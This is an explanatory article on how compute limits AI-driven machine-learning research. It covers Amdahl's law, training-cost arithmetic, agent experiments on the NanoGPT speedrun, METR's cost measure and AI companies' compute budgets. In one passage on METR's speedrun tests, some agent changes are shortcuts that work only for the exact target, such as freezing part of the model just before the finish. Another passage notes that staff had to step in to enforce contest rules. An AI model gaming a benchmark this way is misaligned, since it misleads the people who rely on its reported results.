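# Compute as a limit on AI-driven machine-learning research

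## What does it mean for compute to limit AI-driven research?

Machine-learning researchers look for better ways to build and train AI models, mostly by experiment. They can rarely predict from theory whether a new training method will work, so they train a model with it and examine the results. Each trial occupies specialised processors for anything from minutes to months. These are usually GPUs, chips first made for computer graphics, though the term here also covers alternatives such as Google's TPUs. Researchers call the processors' capacity over time *compute*, and measure it in GPU-hours (one chip in use for one hour) or FLOP (single arithmetic operations on numbers with fractions).

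AI agents, meaning language models that run code, use tools and work on a task for hours with little supervision, now do much of the work around these trials, but the trials still have to be run. An agent may write a training script in ten minutes that still needs three days on the cluster. Some researchers expect that wait to cap any acceleration of AI progress, while others expect agents to find ways to learn as much from fewer GPU-hours. Following a single piece of research from start to finish helps show what they disagree about.

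### One cycle of research

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new optimiser (the rule by which training adjusts a model's parameters) reaches the same quality as the old one with less compute. Someone first has to decide that this question should get time and chips before others. Someone then writes code for the new optimiser, a baseline and the tests that compare them. The job waits in a queue until enough GPUs are free. During the run, someone has to watch for crashes and signs of unstable training. On large runs this takes rules of thumb and quick interventions, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. When the run ends, the team compares the two models, checks whether a bug could explain the difference, and decides whether to drop the idea, repeat the test at a larger size or build the optimiser into the next model. Whatever the team decides,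 it usually needs another run.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an attempt by the research organisation Epoch AI to list everything that AI researchers do, divides the same loop into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Five of the six consist of cognitive labour (thinking, writing and talking), which either people or agents can supply. The "run" phase also involves labour, since somebody must repair clusters when they break, but its central part is a physical process that takes time, and cognitive labour cannot substitute for that process while it is under way.

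### What agents do in late 2026

Coding has changed most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a stock-market filing covered by Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company put Claude's share of code "contributions" above 90% for September. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, because the first counts lines of merged code and the filing does not define a contribution, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

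Agents are also good at carrying out an experiment once somebody has specified it. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the responsible debugging flag in about two hours, while the company would normally have expected this to take two to three days of work.

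The evidence on choosing what to do next is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time. But the human had chosen badly in all of these moments. In 127 other moments, when the human's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

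In September 2026, Anthropic gave a broader measure by rating its AI research and development work on Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from 0 (no use of AI) to 5 (fully autonomous). Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, by this rating, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*), and it acknowledges the risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

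OpenAI describes a similar situation among its own staff in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

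All of these figures come from companies that sell the agents, and the companies chose what to measure. METR, an outside evaluation nonprofit, has since examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company develops its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even by the companies' own account, people still choose the questions. Headcounts also leave out the compute that agents use for the other steps. Anthropic observes that writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time but still require compute.

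### Three uses for the same chips

An AI company uses its compute in three ways. Economists who model AI research treat these uses as separate inputs, as in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

*Experiment compute* goes to runs whose purpose is to learn something, like the optimiser test above. *Training compute* goes to the final run that produces a model for release. *Inference compute* goes to running existing models, both for customers and for the company's own research agents, which use chips for every line they write and every log they read.

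Agents' use of compute has grown quickly. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000. Business Standard reported that the value of internal Claude use at Anthropic rose more than 250-fold between January and September, and that from April it exceeded the company's monthly wage bill (excluding pay in shares). Both companies value this use at the prices they charge customers, which may differ from what the chips cost them, but the amount is no longer negligible. A company that puts more agents to work on research needs chips to run them, and if its stock of chips is fixed, it has to take those chips from experiments, training or serving customers.

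An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips can move quickly between models within one kind of research work. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement-learning work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Researchers found other uses for the chips within days, as one would expect if they had more experiments in mind than they had compute to run. The episode doesn't show how easily a company would take chips away from paying customers.

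### Latency and throughput

"Not enough compute" can mean two different things, and more chips cure one of them much better than the other.

*Latency* is how long a single run takes, and *throughput* is how many runs a cluster completes in a given time. If an experiment needs 100 GPUs for 24 hours, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs can run ten such experiments at once, so it completes ten a day and an eleventh has to wait. Doubling the cluster raises throughput to twenty a day, but each run still takes 24 hours.

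The company could instead spread each experiment over 200 GPUs to try to get the result in 12 hours, but adding GPUs speeds up training only up to a point. Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the GPUs process a batch of examples, pool their results and adjust the model's parameters before the next step begins. With more GPUs, each has less to calculate per step, but pooling takes at least as long, so eventually the GPUs spend most of their time exchanging numbers. Bigger batches would keep them busy calculating, but beyond some size the extra examples improve each step very little. Training therefore still requires a long sequence of steps that must happen one after another.

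Throughput therefore limits how many ideas a laboratory can try at once, and latency limits how quickly it can work through a series of experiments that each depend on the last. Ten dependent experiments of one day each take ten days, and a thousand idle GPUs make little difference. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay on whether AI could improve AI software ever faster on fixed hardware, treats the two limits as separate obstacles: a fixed stock of compute restricts how many experiments can run in parallel, and each new generation of model could take months to train.

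### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

A step in a process is a *bottleneck* when speeding up the other steps hardly speeds up the whole. An input can also be a bottleneck, when increasing the other inputs adds little unless that input increases too. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to how strongly the inputs complement each other, meaning how poorly one can replace another.

For steps that follow one another there is a simple formula. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967 about programs running on several processors at once: the part of a program that cannot be divided among them sets a ceiling on the gain. If a fraction *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes

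1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* grows, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*).

For example, a research cycle of ten working days might include four days of coding, four days of waiting for runs, and two days of reading the results and making decisions. These shares are illustrative, and real ones vary by project.

| What changes | Coding | Waiting for runs | Deciding | Whole cycle | Speed-up | Waiting as a share of the cycle |
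|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 days | 4 days | 2 days | 10 days | 1x | 40% |
| Coding ten times faster | 0.4 days | 4 days | 2 days | 6.4 days | 1.56x | 63% |
| Instant coding | 0 days | 4 days | 2 days | 6 days | 1.67x | 67% |
| Instant coding and deciding | 0 days | 4 days | 0 days | 4 days | 2.5x | 100% |

Most of the possible gain from faster coding comes from the early speedups. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the volume of code per engineer in the three months to September 2026 was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Volume of code is a poor guide to time saved, and Anthropic called an earlier eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain. But even if coding did become 45 times faster, the cycle in the table would run 1.64 times as fast, compared with 1.56 times if coding became ten times faster. The share of the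 cycle spent waiting for runs matters far more. If runs took up only a tenth of the cycle, instant coding and deciding would make research ten times faster; if they took up four-fifths, it would be only 1.25 times faster.

When coding takes less time, human work can also become a bottleneck, alongside waiting for runs. At Anthropic, human review of code became one as the volume of code rose. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August agents working interactively with staff put in six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that human attention now limits what the agents produce. Their study also found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. These companies fall somewhere in the middle rows of the table,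 where people still account for a good part of the delay. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" and thinks it may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish, which is what we would expect from the last column of the table.

The formula can overstate or understate the speedup from faster coding. It treats the four days of waiting as fixed, but in practice they include time in the queue. If the cluster is already full, a team that codes faster submits jobs faster, but the cluster completes no more of them. The queue lengthens, and the 1.56x speedup shrinks towards 1x. However, researchers work on a second project while a job runs, and agents can work on several more, so a long wait slows a laboratory with spare GPUs less than the table implies. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown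 significantly since 2025, so we can't tell from this record how much of the increase came from the agents.

The two camps disagree over the assumption that agents won't change the runs themselves. The four days stay fixed only if nobody makes the training code faster, tests the idea on a smaller model, stops a hopeless run on its first afternoon or picks a better question to begin with, and agents might do any of these. Claude's 52-fold speed-up was in training code, although Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain that real training runs would see, since the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Forethought bases much of its case on the possibility that agents will make runs more efficient. Better algorithms have done this for experiments and training runs in the past, so automated researchers might keep shortening the step that holds them up.

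## How many experiments can agents run on a fixed number of GPUs?

It depends mostly on the size of the experiments. Training a language model takes roughly this much arithmetic:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations (FLOP) that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP.

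Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If each GPU does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the run needs 300,000 GPU-seconds, or about 83 GPU-hours.

That speed is lower than the maximum that chip makers advertise, because a GPU spends part of its time moving data, but it is close to what people get in practice. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy publishes *nanochat*, a small open-source kit for training language models (Karpathy, 2025). Its standard run takes 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 4.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each GPU. Karpathy puts the rent for an H100 at about $3 an hour, so the 83 GPU-hours would cost about $250.

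Now suppose a laboratory has 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours.

| Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | GPU-hours per run | Rent at $3 an hour | Runs in 30 days on 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83 | $250 | about 8,600 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 8,300 | $25,000 | 86 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 833,000 | $2.5 million | 0.86 |

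The table assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio, so a model ten times larger trains on ten times as much data and needs a hundred times as much compute. The laboratory can try thousands of ideas a month at the smallest size, but a single run at the largest would occupy every GPU for 35 days. The biggest AI companies have far more than 1,000 GPUs, but the ratios between the rows are the same for any cluster.

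These numbers are optimistic. They hold only if every GPU is busy all month, no run crashes, and a GPU works equally fast however many others share the run. They also leave out the compute for testing the finished models and running the agents. The formula is for models that use all their parameters on every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of them, and for those only the active parameters should be counted. Reinforcement learning needs a different estimate because the model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them, and the formula leaves out the inference compute this takes.

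The table also counts runs, and one experiment usually needs several. Two runs of identical code give slightly different results because each starts from different random parameters, so researchers average several runs to tell a real improvement from luck. The random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs. If a team runs a new method and a baseline three times each, the month's 8,600 runs are enough for about 1,440 experiments, and the 86 runs are enough for 14.

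### When agents propose runs faster than the cluster clears them

The cluster completes 288 small runs a day at 83 GPU-hours each. If every agent proposes ten runs a day, 20 agents would keep about 70% of the GPUs busy, and 29 would fill the cluster. Forty agents would submit 400 runs a day, 112 more than the cluster can complete. After 30 days, 3,360 runs would be waiting, and a new one would wait almost 12 days to start. With 80 agents, the cluster would still complete 288 runs a day, and the wait after 30 days would be 53 days.

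When runs are larger, it takes far fewer agents to use all the GPUs. The same cluster completes fewer than three runs a day of the 10-billion-parameter model, so a single agent could keep it fully occupied.

Extra agents can still affect which results the laboratory gets. With 3,360 jobs waiting, knowing which 300 are worth running would help a great deal. This takes research judgement, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results, which researchers often call taste. Agents could also make the jobs smaller, provided that small runs predict the results of large ones.

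### Five-minute runs on one GPU

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is an extreme example of the second route. It gives an AI agent one GPU and a short program that trains a small language model. The agent changes the program, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the change if the score improved, discards it if not, and starts again. A person writes only a page of instructions. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. If the GPU costs $3 an hour, each experiment costs about 25 cents.

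The fixed time limit makes changes comparable even when the agent alters the model's size. But the agent is then searching for the best model that its GPU can train in five minutes, so results from different machines aren't comparable.

The accounts of what the loop achieved are mainly second-hand. According to Verdent, a software vendor that relays VentureBeat's reporting, Karpathy ran 700 experiments over two days. On one GPU, 700 five-minute runs take 58 hours, so either "two days" is rough or he used more than one GPU. Apidog, another vendor, writes that the agent tested its ideas on small 12-layer models and that the best changes also worked in nanochat's 24-layer model. These changes cut the time to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 to 1.65 hours on eight GPUs, or by 18%. RepoPilot, an automated summary of the nanochat code, dates the faster time to March 14, 2026,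 ten days after the previous record.

If those accounts are right, the agent's whole search used less compute than four full runs of the model it improved. Seven hundred five-minute runs on single GPUs use about 58 GPU-hours, and one full run at the old speed used 16. With the same compute, the agent could have tested only three ideas at full size.

### The same kind of loop on more GPUs

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun provides a larger test. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed quality as efficiently as possible. On the main track, contestants try to reduce the training time on eight H100s, and 82 records have cut it from about 45 minutes to under two. On another track, they try to reduce the number of training steps and can change only the optimiser and a few related settings, while the model and data stay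 fixed.

METR (2026) recommends contests like this for measuring agents because the task resembles real AI research and has a long record of human progress to compare against. As recently as 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al.) found that the leading models struggled even to reproduce improvements that people had already made, including when they had detailed hints.

A year later, in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, worked on the step-counting track for two weeks. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200 chips, the equivalent of 42 GPUs running day and night. Claude's best recipe set a record by reaching the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. The same GPU-hours would have been enough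 for about 170 runs of the 1-billion-parameter model in the table, or fewer than two of the 10-billion one.

The agents' share of the 2% gain is unclear, because they could read the human contestants' latest entries and built heavily on them. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart a stalled agent.

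The agents also didn't use all the compute they had, and neither had a queue of good ideas to run when a GPU became free. Claude kept deciding it had finished, spent about 22 hours of its first session waiting for a reply, and left spare machines idle. Codex hardly ever stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

Prime Intellect's follow-up, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, compared 18 models on the step-counting track in 153 attempts, each with eight H200s and no internet access. All began with a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. After 24 hours, Claude Fable 5's best attempt had cut this to 3,010 steps and GPT-5.5's best had cut it to 3,234, so Fable 5 removed five times as many steps with the same 192 GPU-hours. The ranking of the models barely changed when Prime Intellect compared them after equal numbers of experiments, so Fable 5's lead didn't come just from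 running more of them.

Almost all the models came up with similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. They differed in how they treated noisy results. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run, or after their own bug made it fail. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests, went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. In 42 of the attempts, the agent discovered that two runs from the same random starting point differ much less than runs from different ones. Comparing methods from a shared starting point let it detect smaller improvements without more compute.

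These results vary a lot between attempts. For most models, Prime Intellect made at least three attempts and continued the best one if it looked promising. Fable 5's eventual result of 2,726 steps, after almost nine days, is therefore a best case. People had claimed a record of 2,600 steps by then.

### What each improvement costs

Counting runs or hours leaves out the price of the agent. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that puts labour, experiments and inference on one scale, in dollars. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. On a smaller budget the agent achieves more, and on a larger one the person does. This assumes that agents pick up easy gains quickly and then run out of them sooner than people, which is the pattern in earlier tests. If *A*(*x*) is the percentage improvement that an agent finds with *x* dollars, and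 people need *c* dollars for each 1%, the horizon is the budget *H* above zero at which

*A*(*H*) = *H*/*c*

METR tried this on the main track of the NanoGPT speedrun. To estimate *c*, it asked two prolific contestants about six of their records. They recalled spending about 140 hours on changes that together made training 9.8% faster. METR also used an AI model to estimate the effort behind the other records, and settled on 16 hours for each 1% of speedup. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounds up to $2,500.

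METR calculated the agents' costs by adding model fees and GPU rent. Six models started from the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds. Each had constant access to 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and coding | $150 an hour | Fees for running the model |
| Experiments | Left out as too small to matter | Rent for the GPUs, 70–90% of the cost of most runs |
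| Cost of improvement | About $2,500 for each 1% | From no real gain to about 1.5% for up to $10,000 |

The agents and the two contestants used compute very differently. Experiments made up most of the agents' bill, even though a speedrun at the starting record takes only 0.19 GPU-hours, or about 57 cents at $3 per GPU-hour. The contestants had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. That is $170 to $500 per record, compared with about $3,600 for their time on a typical record. They mostly worked on a single GPU, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR thinks its set-up encouraged waste because the agents always had 32 GPUs available.

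METR then re-ran the agents' solutions to rule out lucky results. The re-runs showed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had achieved nothing, so their horizon is $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 was second, with a speedup of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. METR estimates that people have put $250,000 worth of work into the speedrun, so the agents' contribution is small by comparison.

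Cheaper GPUs would have made little difference. Opus 4.8 found a 1.5% improvement in total, which people could have achieved for $3,750. Even if its experiments had been free, its horizon could not have exceeded $3,750 unless it had used the savings to find something new. It might have found a little more, because the newer models were still making slow progress when their budgets ran out, and each doubling of spending added a roughly similar amount.

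Quadrupling the GPUs from eight to 32 roughly doubled the speed at which the agents used their inference budget. In the earlier trials with eight, the shortage of GPUs had slowed the work, and the agents spent more time waiting between experiments. METR also had the impression that the agents tried slightly more ambitious things with 32.

The agents made less impressive use of the extra runs. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, and singled out a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 found by studying its own timing logs. But the maintainer described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" and expected them to be less useful for other models. Some were shortcuts that only worked for this exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before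 the finish.

An agent can search like this only when each run takes little compute. Trying 650 variants of the speedrun model once each takes about 120 GPU-hours. Doing the same with the 10-billion-parameter model would take 5.4 million GPU-hours, or seven and a half months on 1,000 GPUs. An agent with the same habits would therefore seem to be limited by its ideas on a small model but by compute on a large one. Better judgement would help in both cases, but it would save far more GPU-hours on the large model.

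The dollar figures are rough, because nobody knows exactly how much work people put into the speedrun. If people could achieve a 1% speedup for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would shrink to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would grow to $14,400. METR also tested agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. The results are already dated, because METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder points out in *METR introduces a new metric*. Fable 5 and Opus 5 were well ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Prime Intellect's comparison, so METR would probably find longer horizons for them.

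### Research without a score to improve

In the speedrun, an agent can check every idea against a number, but much research has no such number because the researcher also has to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this kind of work with *shadow evaluations*. An agent is given the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer, and has to write its own paper. The original paper's authors, who have spent months on the same question, then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

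They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One is about whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into separate traits, and then measure and control those traits by changing the model's parameters. The other is about how to detect, without knowing the correct answers for the new data, when a change in the data has made a model for analysing tables less accurate.

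Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions. For each, it had $3,000 to run the model and its helpers, a separate allowance of GPU time, and six days, including a one-day extension. The original authors helped set the budgets, based on what they thought each question needed. The agents had full internet access and could check at any time how much money, GPU time and working time they had left.

The agents handled the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They ran hundreds of experiments over hundreds of GPU-hours. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

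Both agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the first ones the original authors tried, but gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The one working on the alarm ruled out all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, based on small tests with artificial changes to the data. It spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that information from inside the model could not improve an alarm. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts can't show that nothing would work. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas first, so giving up early left them with the least interesting ones.

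Kirgis and colleagues had told the two agents to get their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over, though both had the time and money.

The agent working on traits spent just over a third of its $3,000, and the one working on the alarm spent about 40%. Neither used up its GPU allowance. One declared the project finished seven hours before its deadline, shortly after another rejection. The agents' judgement limited these projects well before compute did. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would only have produced longer papers with the same faults, because the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data and hardly at all to the number of experiments. However, the original authors used far more GPU-hours, so a better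 agent might have needed a larger allowance.

A second system failed in a different way, by using up its inference budget. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left for inference by the time it began testing its best candidate on a larger scale. An agent that planned better would have kept some of the money for that test.

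Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

Agents have done much better on an open research problem that comes with a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. The agents could score each idea by measuring the strong model's performance. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies can be scored like this. If most of it can, agents may already be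 able to fill a large cluster with worthwhile runs, and the number of GPU-hours would then limit how many of their ideas get tested.

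## How much compute do AI companies give to research, and how fast can it grow?

Few public estimates divide an AI company's compute spending among experiments, final training runs and running models for customers (inference). The best of them covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and development, and $1.8 billion on inference. It estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models, and the other 90% to test runs, making synthetic training data, basic research and other development work.

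The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last months of the year. OpenAI listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but it spreads the cost of research compute over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for research compute. It added the two categories together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

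Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs from the hardware used. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive of the models, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplied together, these ranges give a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the high estimate is less than a quarter of the $5 billion total, so final runs were probably a small part of it unless the investor documents were badly wrong.

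If Epoch AI is right that OpenAI deferred another $1 billion of its research bill to later years, its compute for research and development cost more than six times as much as its salaries, which were about $700 million in the same year. This counts the deferred amount, the $1 billion for research compute, and about $2.5 billion that OpenAI booked as training but didn't spend on the final runs of released models. Some discussions of AI research count only the $1 billion for research compute, which makes it look only 1.4 times as expensive as staff. The larger ratio fits better with a remark by Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, that compute costs his team far more than its employees do (quoted in Buntz 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*).

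At $3 per GPU-hour, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI didn't spend on final runs would buy 1.5 billion GPU-hours. That is enough for 1,800 runs of the 100-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, but only 4 to 17 runs as large as GPT-4.5. So OpenAI could afford many small experiments but very few near-frontier ones, which are a substantial fraction of the size of the largest training runs of their time.

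### Figures for 2025 and 2026

More recent figures cover more money but are less detailed, and none of them separates experiments from final runs.

| Company and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) | Epoch AI, from investor documents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
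| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion (66%) | At most $3.0 billion (34%) | Tom's Hardware, from the company's stock-market filing |

The even split at OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. Half of that would be $8.5 billion, close to the $9 billion that Epoch AI had earlier given as OpenAI's projected research and development compute for the year. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development. That figure isn't a measure of compute, because companies'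 research budgets also include researchers' pay and other costs.

Epoch AI took its 2025 figures for Anthropic from reporting near the end of that year. They add up to $6.8 billion, slightly less than the $7.3 billion the Wall Street Journal later found in the company's draft prospectus, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to an analysis of its accounts in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, and Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. The remaining $5.9 billion includes training, experiments and Anthropic staff's use of Claude.

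Research and development took a smaller share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024, but at Anthropic the share rose from about 52% in the first half of 2025 to 66% a year later. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over that year, so a company can take on many more customers without reducing research's share of its compute. Anthropic's spending on compute for research, training and internal use grew about fivefold.

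Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that, in one week of July 2026, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research and development compute and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Even if the whole 12% was inference for agents, far more compute went to other things.

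### Rationing at Google

Individual researchers can be short of compute even at a company that has a lot of it. Google has its own TPUs, and Epoch AI estimates that its research lab, Google DeepMind, had the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025. That would put it second only to OpenAI, although the figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. Yet in May 2026, current and former employees told Bloomberg that computing power at Google had become scarce and was available mostly to people on high-priority projects. The Los Angeles Times also ran the article, under the title *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*.

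One of them was Andrew Dai, who worked in Google's AI lab. In the summer of 2025 he photographed a board game he was playing and asked Gemini, the company's main AI model, who was winning. Gemini couldn't tell, and neither could rival models. Dai wanted to build a model that understood images better, but after talking to colleagues he concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google. He left and founded a startup, Elorian, to work on the problem.

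DeepMind competes for TPUs with Google's search business and its cloud business, which rents them to outside customers. Some researchers told Bloomberg they felt they were losing out to paying customers.

Within DeepMind, research projects compete for compute mostly with Gemini. Google Brain, one of the two labs merged into today's DeepMind in 2023, used to give each researcher credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where the price rose and fell with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits and borrowed from people who were asleep or on holiday. Google still has a pool of compute for individuals, but Dai said that it shrinks when the company is training a large model. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one large training run, and some people abandoned their work.

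Rationing also affects which questions researchers study. According to Dai, researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because these are easier to justify to leadership. Ioannis Antonoglou, another former DeepMind researcher, thought the company gave too little compute to the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. He left in 2024 to found a startup with a colleague.

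Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to its most important priorities, balancing current customers' needs against long-term research. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, has said that the company's leaders make sure DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models. He has also said of the whole company, "We are compute constrained in the near term." Google Cloud's backlog of contracted work had nearly doubled in a quarter, to more than $460 billion.

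Most of the researchers Bloomberg names have left to run or join startups, and they have reasons to make independence sound attractive. But Google's reply is compatible with their account, since a process that puts important projects first will leave other projects with little compute. Anna Goldie's experience also suggests that priorities mattered as much as the total supply. Google offered her more compute to stay, but she left, and her startup, which has raised $335 million, has found about as much elsewhere.

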